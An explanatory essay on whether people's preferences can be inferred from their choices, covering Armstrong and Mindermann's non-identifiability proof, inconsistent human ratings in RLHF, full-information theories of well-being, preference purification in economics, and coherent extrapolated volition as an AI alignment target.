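| A fixed habit that ignores rewards | 0 for everything | No, because nothing matters to her |

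The first pair is the one Evans and colleagues had in mind. The other three can reproduce anyone's behaviour, however strange. The first pair also has a mirror image. If *p* is a planner and *R* a reward function, define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

because the two minus signs cancel. A person who wants the café and plans naively therefore behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wants and the reversed planner.

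Watching Alice for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Every reward function fits her behaviour, since each can be paired with a habit that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Some other ambiguities in utility functions are harmless, such as doubling every utility, which changes nobody's ranking, but this one matters to anyone who wants to help Alice. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

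The proof also means that a reward function that fits a person's choices is no evidence that the person has a stable preference. The rational pair fits even the person with circular preferences between tea, coffee and juice, because its reward function can value tea differently depending on the other options.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, and a perverse planner seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

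1. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who already has a program for the behaviour can turn it into the rational, perverse or habit pair by adding a few lines. For the habit pair, the program serves as the planner, and the reward function is zero everywhere. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
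3. The pair that most people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The third step is a conjecture, supported by the fact that people disagree about what counts as irrational. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the reasonable pair depends on who is judging, it must contain information that the behaviour does not.

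That step is open to challenge. Perhaps people's brains do contain something like a planner and a set of wants. The shortest program for their behaviour might then work by running one on the other, and the reasonable pair would be about as simple as the three strange ones. But the pairs would still be nearly tied, and the choice of programming language could determine which was a few characters shorter. The mirror image of the reasonable pair would also be about as simple, since reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting the program's running time as well as its length does not favour the reasonable pair either.

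### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

To get further, an observer has to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them. Evans and colleagues' model depends on several. It covers only people who plan well apart from false beliefs, discounting, naivety and random slips, so it rules out perverse planners in advance. It also assumes that the undiscounted total measures what Alice really wants, which gives her preference at the start of her walk priority over her preference at the door.

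People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. An observer could use these assumptions by asking people to judge each other's choices. This would probably work for choices about doughnuts, but less well for Allais's gambles, where thoughtful people disagree about whether the common answers are a mistake.

Another possibility is to make assumptions about how people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who chooses badly at first and improves with practice, much as in Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. In another, their behaviour settles into the random utility rule. The researchers prove guarantees for some methods of inferring what such a person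 wants, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who matches a very confident opponent's bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are opposite, but she reasons well in both cases and takes the same action. Someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about his manner could tell which aim she had.

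Psychologists collect evidence of this kind when they time people's choices or ask them to list their thoughts. But they still have to make assumptions about what the evidence means. A researcher who finds a signal in the player's brain has to decide whether it represents the cards or the opponent. Alice's statement afterwards that she regrets the doughnut is also behaviour, and a habit that ignores rewards could produce it.

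Experiments that change memory or effort have the same problem. An observer who knows what someone would do in every situation already knows what they would choose with the snacks hidden and with the snacks in view, so the experiment alone rules nothing out. It becomes informative if we assume that uncovering a snack changes what people know but not how much they like it. This assumption rules out any reward function that values a chocolate bar differently when it is hidden, and so rules out the rational pair for anyone whose ranking changes when the snacks are uncovered.

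A second assumption is that better information and less effort help people get what they want. This rules out the perverse planner. If a perverse person could see the snacks, they would get better at picking the one they liked least. Under this assumption, we can use the choices people make with help to work out which of the two opposite reward functions is theirs.

Both assumptions seem safe for choices between snacks, but the second can fail when an experimenter removes only one limit. Restoring the diner's memories of restaurant B without correcting the calculation made the diner switch from the better restaurant to the worse one. An experimenter who assumed that better memory always helps would have concluded that the diner preferred the worse restaurant. With gambles, researchers using different tests for mistakes have reached opposite conclusions about the same choices.

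### Ratings that train language models

Developers rely on assumptions like these when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. The developers then fit a reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. For pairs of answers, the reward model commonly uses the random utility rule, which treats every judgement as a steady preference plus chance error.

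Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of these judgements don't express a preference. They describe three ways a rating can mislead. The rater may have no attitude to the answer and give a number only because the task requires one. The rater may construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Or the rating may be a measurement effect, as when someone misreads the answer or misunderstands the scale. They classify the remaining ratings as genuine preferences, some more settled than others.

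They looked for cases in an existing dataset where the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
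| Measurement effect | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The table describes only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show that people lack an attitude to most of what they rate. The classification also rests on a normative assumption, because Ghafouri and colleagues decided for each case whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and similar small talk, so they put all 18 such cases in the first category. They acknowledge that having no attitude and having a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

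Perfect recall and effortless calculation would probably affect the three kinds of rating differently. Someone who could read carefully without effort would notice that a reply just repeated the question. Someone judging the reply about Kanye West would see each time that it was balanced and evasive, but would still have to decide which mattered more. A person with no attitude to a greeting would have nothing to recall or work out, though they might still give the same score twice, only because they remembered the first one.

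Wording also affects people's answers. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a language model were. When two requests meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. Someone who gives every request a 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who score near the top of a scale have less room to vary. It is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better language model.

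Repeating the questions would also fail to show that people interpret them differently. When asked how helpful an answer is, one person may judge whether it is informative, another whether it is comforting, and a third whether they can act on it. Each person could give the same ratings every time, and the average would still mix answers to three different questions.

A rater who picks each of two answers half the time may like them equally, may be choosing very carelessly, or may have no view of either. These cases call for different responses, but developers can't distinguish between them using the choices alone. A more elaborate model of error, such as one that gives each rater a separate error rate, wouldn't solve this problem.

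### Torn, indifferent or forced to choose

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate some of these cases by modelling how a person gets from their priorities to an answer. They consider people who help design an automated rule, such as one that decides who receives a donated kidney. Each person has several priorities with different weights. When the person compares two options, the model adds up the support for each option separately. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and the difference measures how clear the choice is.

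In the invented examples below, a person is indifferent if the sum is below 0.25, and torn if the sum is higher but the difference is less than a quarter of it:

| Support for A | Support for B | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Prefers A |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Torn |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Indifferent |

The random utility rule uses only the difference between the options' utilities, so it treats the last two people identically. Flanigan and Si give the examples of a runaway trolley that will hit either someone's mother or 1,000 strangers, and one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In both cases, a forced choice is recorded as a preference.

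A person who is torn does not have a complete ranking, so no utility function can represent their preferences, even though each of their priorities has one. Perfect recall and effortless calculation might not help, since someone can know everything relevant about both groups and still be unable to choose. Flanigan and Si combine the weighted priorities into a single total, but they decline to call that total the person's preference.

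Researchers used simulations to estimate how much is lost when people have to choose even if they are torn or indifferent. The simulated people had five priorities and answered normally unless they were torn or indifferent. In those cases, they tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive priority or favoured whoever resembled them. The learner's estimates of their priorities were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, the resulting decisions still lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst single decision, the loss was 17% to 39% of the most that any decision could put at stake.

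Letting people say that they couldn't decide made learning much faster. In one set of simulations, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% when people had to choose and their errors followed the random utility rule exactly. Letting them also say whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference. Real people might use such an option to avoid thinking, which the simulated people never did. But many do seem to need it. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation and found signs of indecision in 18.

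Some priorities don't show up in comparisons at all. Suppose someone is designing a rule for giving out two identical goods, one at a time, each to either their relative or a stranger. The designer gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. When asked who should get the first good, the designer can't apply equality without knowing who will get the second. Equality favours the relative if the second will go to the stranger, and the stranger if the second will go to the relative. These possibilities cancel out, leaving only the small preference for family. The same happens when the designer is asked about the second good.

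A learner that relies on these answers will give both goods to the relative. Under the designer's own weights, that rule scores 0.10, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal the weight on equality in a case like this. The problem comes from asking about one decision at a time, so it can arise even if the designer remembers and calculates perfectly.

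They suggest asking people for their priorities and using these to interpret the comparisons. In this example, asking whether both goods should go to the same person would reveal the concern for equality. But people can construct an answer to that question too, and someone may say that equality matters most because it sounds right. A researcher could check by showing the designer complete rules some weeks later, including both recipients' totals, and seeing whether the designer still chooses the equal split when another rule would give the relative more.

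## The fully informed self

Anyone who infers what people want from what they choose has to assume something about which choices are mistakes. Many philosophers have assumed that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. Philosophers call this a full-information theory of a person's good, and Henry Sidgwick considered a version of it in 1874. For example, someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, would not want to drink it if they knew what it was. The diner who remembers every visit and counts the travel is a less urgent example.

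Such a theory would give each person a fixed utility function if their informed self could rank all the options and if every way of becoming informed led to the same ranking. Critics doubt both conditions.

### What the informed self wants and what it advises

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asks which desires would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood might lose a lifelong dislike of dogs after repeatedly thinking about how rarely they bite. If the dislike survives, Brandt counts it as rational. The relevant facts are only those supported by the science of the day or other public evidence, so the person doesn't need to know everything. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern Branwen quotes the philosopher Don Loeb's objection that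 limiting the facts to current science makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live.

Peter Railton's 1986 version of the informed self knows everything about the person and their circumstances, and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what it wants. But such a self would have different needs from the person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. The informed self already knows, so it has no wish to look it up.

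Railton therefore makes the informed self an adviser. In simplified form, the two versions are:

- **Brandt:** something is good for you if you would want it once you were informed.
- **Railton:** something is good for you if your informed self, considering your actual situation, would want you to want it.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) illustrates the difference with wine. An informed self who has tasted every wine may want an expensive bottle, but knows that the actual person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. Shemmer also points out that Railton's version doesn't say how the adviser should adjust its own wants to suit the actual person. The definition therefore allows a perverse adviser who wants leisure for itself and drudgery for the actual person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because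 benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

Another critic, David Enoch, asks why anyone who bases a person's good on their desires should improve those desires at all. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch thinks improving desires likewise makes sense only if there is already a right answer for them to match.

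Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there are facts to get right, but they are about what each option would be like. A desire that rests on a false picture is not really a desire for the option as it is. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values*, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about it. Sobel thinks the informed self should have, in Sidgwick's words, "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". He accepts that the argument for informed desires weakens if nobody could have such a forecast, and he had argued fifteen years earlier that nobody could.

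### Comparing lives from the inside

The earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994), calls the full-information approach unworkable. Sobel first claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them. A description of fame or parenthood leaves out what it is like for the person who has it. To rank such lives, the informed self would have to live each of them, which it might do in two ways.

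The informed self could live each possible life one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already experienced several of their possible first kisses can't experience the next as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Alternatively, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. It would then experience each first kiss as a first kiss, but it would still remember all of them when it compared the lives.

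An invented example shows why this is a problem. Nora could stay in her village or become a singer, and she rates each life from 0 to 10:

| How Nora learns about the two lives | Village | Stage | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the village, then on stage, remembering both | 8 | 6 | Village |
| Lives on stage, then in the village, remembering both | 4 | 7 | Stage |
| Lives each with no memory of the other | 8 | 7 | Village |
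| Recovers both memories and looks back | 5 | 6 | Stage |

The village seems dull to her after the stage, and the stage seems lonely after the village. If she forgets one life before living the other, she appears to prefer the village, rating it 8 and the stage 7. But she gives the 8 as a villager who has never heard applause and the 7 as a singer who has never known all her neighbours, so the villager and the singer may use the scale as differently as two strangers would.

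Once Nora recovers both memories, she can compare the two lives. She remembers exactly how content she was in the village and that she rated it 8. She also remembers the applause, and now thinks the villager was easily pleased. Her memory is accurate, but she judges the village by different tastes from those of the villager, the singer or the Nora who has yet to decide. Perfect recall has created a new evaluator, so her ranking shows what the original Nora would come to think, not necessarily what she already preferred.

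With the hidden snacks, we could safely assume that restoring the missing information doesn't change how much a person likes chocolate. Sobel argues that this assumption fails for whole lives, because the experience that informs a person also changes them. The perfect recall imagined so far covers only the person's own past, but even that might change someone. A man of seventy who suddenly remembered every day of his youth as vividly as yesterday might no longer have the same tastes.

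Muehlhauser and Williamson describe three further objections from Sobel's paper. Recovering the memories of so many lives at once might drive the informed self mad, and requiring it to stay sane may not help if anyone similar enough to the original person would break down. There may also be too many advisers, because informed versions of Nora at 20 and at 50 could disagree, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary. The informed self might also be so used to its own powers that it sees ordinary life as we might see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

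In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two related objections that Connie Rosati published the same year. One is that people may not care what their informed self wants. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to understand how much this hurts them. Her informed self has that empathy and advises her to be gentler, but she may not care about this advice. She need not follow it any more than someone who hates chocolate must order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, similarly thinks that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

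Rosati's other objection is about personality. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. Only someone who is already a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer either. Choosing between ice cream flavours is easier, because eating liquorice leaves a person with the same tastes as eating peach would.

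### Replies that ask less of the adviser

Several replies accept an adviser who falls short of perfection. Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that a perfect adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests that full information could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, which Rosati might accept. This adviser would still know about the bleach, but might not know what it would be like to be a singer, and so might have no view about whether Nora should become one.

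Other defenders deny that the adviser has to live each life. Anton Tupa, whose thesis Branwen summarises, argues that the adviser could judge a life correctly from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. A doctor who has never had a migraine can know that it is worse than a mild headache. This argument works well when the facts clearly favour one option. It is less convincing for Nora's choice between the village and the stage, because she could know every fact about both and still wonder how much the applause would come to matter to her.

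Rosati worries that the adviser's wishes may not move people. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are already among their motives. If the tactless friend wants to be kinder than she is, an adviser who starts from her motives starts partly from that wish. Sarch (2010) instead challenges the premise that something must be able to engage a person's concern to be good for them, arguing that none of Rosati's arguments shows this.

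Another reply is to compare lives two at a time and add up the results. Branwen describes a points scheme like this for handling ties and circular preferences. Suppose a win earns two points and a tie one, and the adviser can't choose between lives X and Y or between Y and Z, but clearly prefers X to Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which gives a complete ranking. But the ranking depends on which lives are compared. Without Z, X and Y would tie. If Z were replaced by a life that Y clearly beat and X only tied with, Y would rank above X. The scores therefore can't serve as a fixed utility function.

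It may be better to leave some pairs of lives unranked. A reader of Branwen's summary compares a person's good to baldness. A sound account of a person's good need not rank every pair of lives, just as a sound definition of "bald" should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair. If some informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better. This preserves the theory, but it leaves the ranking incomplete, so no single utility function can represent it.

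Sobel also kept the theory. In his 2009 paper he still considers informed desires the most plausible account of well-being, though he grants that serious criticisms remain, including his own.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists have had a similar argument about much smaller choices. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein recommend steering people towards the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists call the attempt to work out those choices preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that correcting for the shell would reveal the agent's consistent preferences.

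Infante and colleagues doubt that people have an inner agent capable of consistent choice. Psychologists try to explain how people actually decide, and a capacity for consistent choice needs explaining as much as a bias does. Some economists identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman calls System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved after fast, automatic thinking and probably depends on it, so they see little reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own.

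Inconsistency alone also doesn't show which choice to correct. In a field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't establish that either the healthy choice or the unhealthy one was a mistake.

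Their main argument is a thought experiment about a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts and Joe's values settle which is better, he will choose it wherever it is on the counter. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. His choice would then depend on the layout of the counter, even with perfect recall and effortless calculation.

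If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that ranking all along. The argument assumes that the facts and Joe's values don't settle the choice, and the thought experiment can't show how often this is the case. Infante and colleagues accept that facts and values sometimes do settle a choice. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who chooses the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing.

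One argument for purification comes from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. They describe a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. Correcting those answers for known distortions seems better than ignoring them. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it does not show that the patient had a consistent preference to estimate.

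Bernheim and Rangel rank options without assuming a fully informed self. They discard choices people made when they couldn't attend to or process the information properly, then rank one option above another only if the remaining choices agree. For Joe, their method might rank both cake and fruit above stale bread but not rank cake and fruit against each other.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. If the position of the cake is irrelevant, Joe can't correctly judge the cake both better and worse than the fruit. But as Infante and colleagues point out, Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked. In their reply to his comments, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

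*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Using the structural kind, an economist can ask what Joe's preferences would be if they were consistent with one another and with his other attitudes, without claiming that a hidden part of Joe has already done the reasoning. This answers the objection about psychology, but a person can often make inconsistent preferences fit together in more than one way, which is the difficulty that Savage's answers to Allais raised.

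*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* groups economists' proposals by the principle they use to infer people's welfare from their choices. Some require that what is good for a person must not vary with context, and others defer to the person's own choices as a consumer. An economist can't easily follow both principles in Joe's case. Thoma (2020) sees this as a problem for the anti-paternalist aim of welfare economics, since an economist who wants to respect Joe's preferences has to decide which of his choices to respect.

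### Two proposals for guiding AI

Some researchers want to use idealised preferences to tell an AI system what to do. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful system should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The system would work out what people would want under those conditions and act only where their wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that people would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. Nearly everyone might then agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings.

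Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether Sobel's objections apply to this proposal. They note that Brandt and Railton were trying to define a person's good, so a single wrong answer counts against them, while Yudkowsky wanted a method for estimating it, which can be useful despite some errors. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version would have to forget anything or remember every life, but none would know all the lives it was voting on. And if most paths led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad.

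Yudkowsky answered Sobel in a comment on their article. He attributes the "better off dead" objection to people feeling losses from their own position more strongly than gains, as owners of mugs may do. An extrapolated self that judged outcomes directly would not experience ordinary life as a terrible loss, and with an accurate model of the actual person, it could see how much that person would enjoy each improvement. He also thinks the self would not need to forget anything, because it could examine a model of each life instead of living it.

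He finds the effect of living lives in sequence harder to deal with, but he doubts that the person who has lived a life is always its best judge. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him some. He would rather judge the possible experiences by his current values. This seems right for heroin, but in Nora's case it would mean that someone who has never sung in public decides how much a singer's happiness counts, even though full information was meant to cure that kind of ignorance.

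Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, set out a different plan in June 2019, a research agenda for building a person's utility function from many partial preferences. These are limited comparisons the person makes in their own thinking, such as preferring a quieter flat when everything else is equal. The person's views about their own preferences would help determine how to weigh them and resolve conflicts between them. Armstrong presents the result as a construction and does not claim that the person had it all along.

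Some partial preferences would come from hypothetical questions that a person can answer after a moment's thought, but the answers can be wrong. Armstrong (2019), in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, gives the example of someone who wants apples today but will be bored with them tomorrow and want oranges. Asked today what they will want tomorrow, they say apples. A utility function that relied on this answer would wrongly rank apples above oranges for tomorrow, even though the person answered honestly.

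One remedy is to ask again tomorrow and build the utility function from answers over time. Another is to ask about a more general wish, such as whether the person wants to follow their changing tastes. Someone who says yes can have a fixed utility function over whole weeks of eating, with variety given a value. A reader of Armstrong's post suspects that people are most inconsistent in these general wishes. A person may want to follow every whim and also to become someone with fewer whims, and another short question is unlikely to settle which wish should take priority.

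### Whether the order of learning matters

Both proposals need a person's views to end up in roughly the same place however the person reaches them. For beliefs about plain facts, there is a good argument that they would. A perfect calculator updates on two pieces of evidence by the rule

new odds = old odds × (strength of evidence 1) × (strength of evidence 2)

The strength of a piece of evidence is how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, given any evidence already considered. The order in which people consider the evidence doesn't change the result, so two people who start with the same beliefs and remember the same evidence should agree.

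Tastes may not work like this. Suppose that Nora starts by valuing a singer's life at 4. A triumphant concert moves her valuation halfway towards 10, and a miserable tour moves it halfway towards 0:

| Order | At the start | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert, then tour | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Tour, then concert | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the village is worth 5 to her, she stays there in one case and leaves in the other. However often she repeats the pair of experiences, she ends near 3.3 if the tour always comes last and near 6.7 if the concert does.

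If Nora instead gave equal weight to her starting view, the concert and the tour, she would reach about 4.7 in either order and stay in the village. If the latest experience counts for more only because her memory of the earlier one has faded, perfect recall should also lead her to the same result in either order. But remembering the concert perfectly won't undo the tour's effect if the tour has changed what she wants from life.

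Nobody can give a real person full information in two different orders and compare the results. The closest evidence comes from the experiments in which people reconsidered their choices, and it is mixed. Some people became more consistent, and others gave up a rule they had been following. Shemmer gives the example of a person whose informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Another informed self with the same information and equally good reasoning might not convert. Shemmer thinks that advice should at least be something the actual person could in principle accept as reasonable, which may rule out "convert" as advice for someone who sees no reason to.

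Philosophers also disagree about whether different people's desires would converge. Michael Smith argued that we can have some confidence that fully rational people would come to want the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that Smith had not given adequate grounds for this. One person's informed selves have more in common than strangers do, since they share a starting point. But that may not be enough to make their desires converge if a first love or a religious conversion can lead them to want different things.

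If the informed selves do end up with different preferences, the person has no single set of fully informed preferences. A theorist could choose one order of learning as the correct one, but would need a reason that does not depend on liking the result. Yudkowsky's proposal is more cautious, because the system would act only on what the extrapolated wishes have in common. All of Nora's informed selves would presumably tell her not to drink the bleach, but if they disagree about the stage, the system would have no instruction about it.

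A parliament could settle more questions by voting, but votes need not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose that Nora could also go to sea, and that three of her informed selves rank the options as follows:

| Informed self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Village | Stage | Sea |
| B | Stage | Sea | Village |
| C | Sea | Village | Stage |

Two of the three selves prefer the village to the stage, two prefer the stage to the sea, and two prefer the sea to the village. Each self's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Trading could break the cycle if A cared far more about the village than the others cared about anything and could offer them something in return. The outcome would then depend on how many votes each self had and what deals the rules allowed, and someone other than Nora would have to write those rules.
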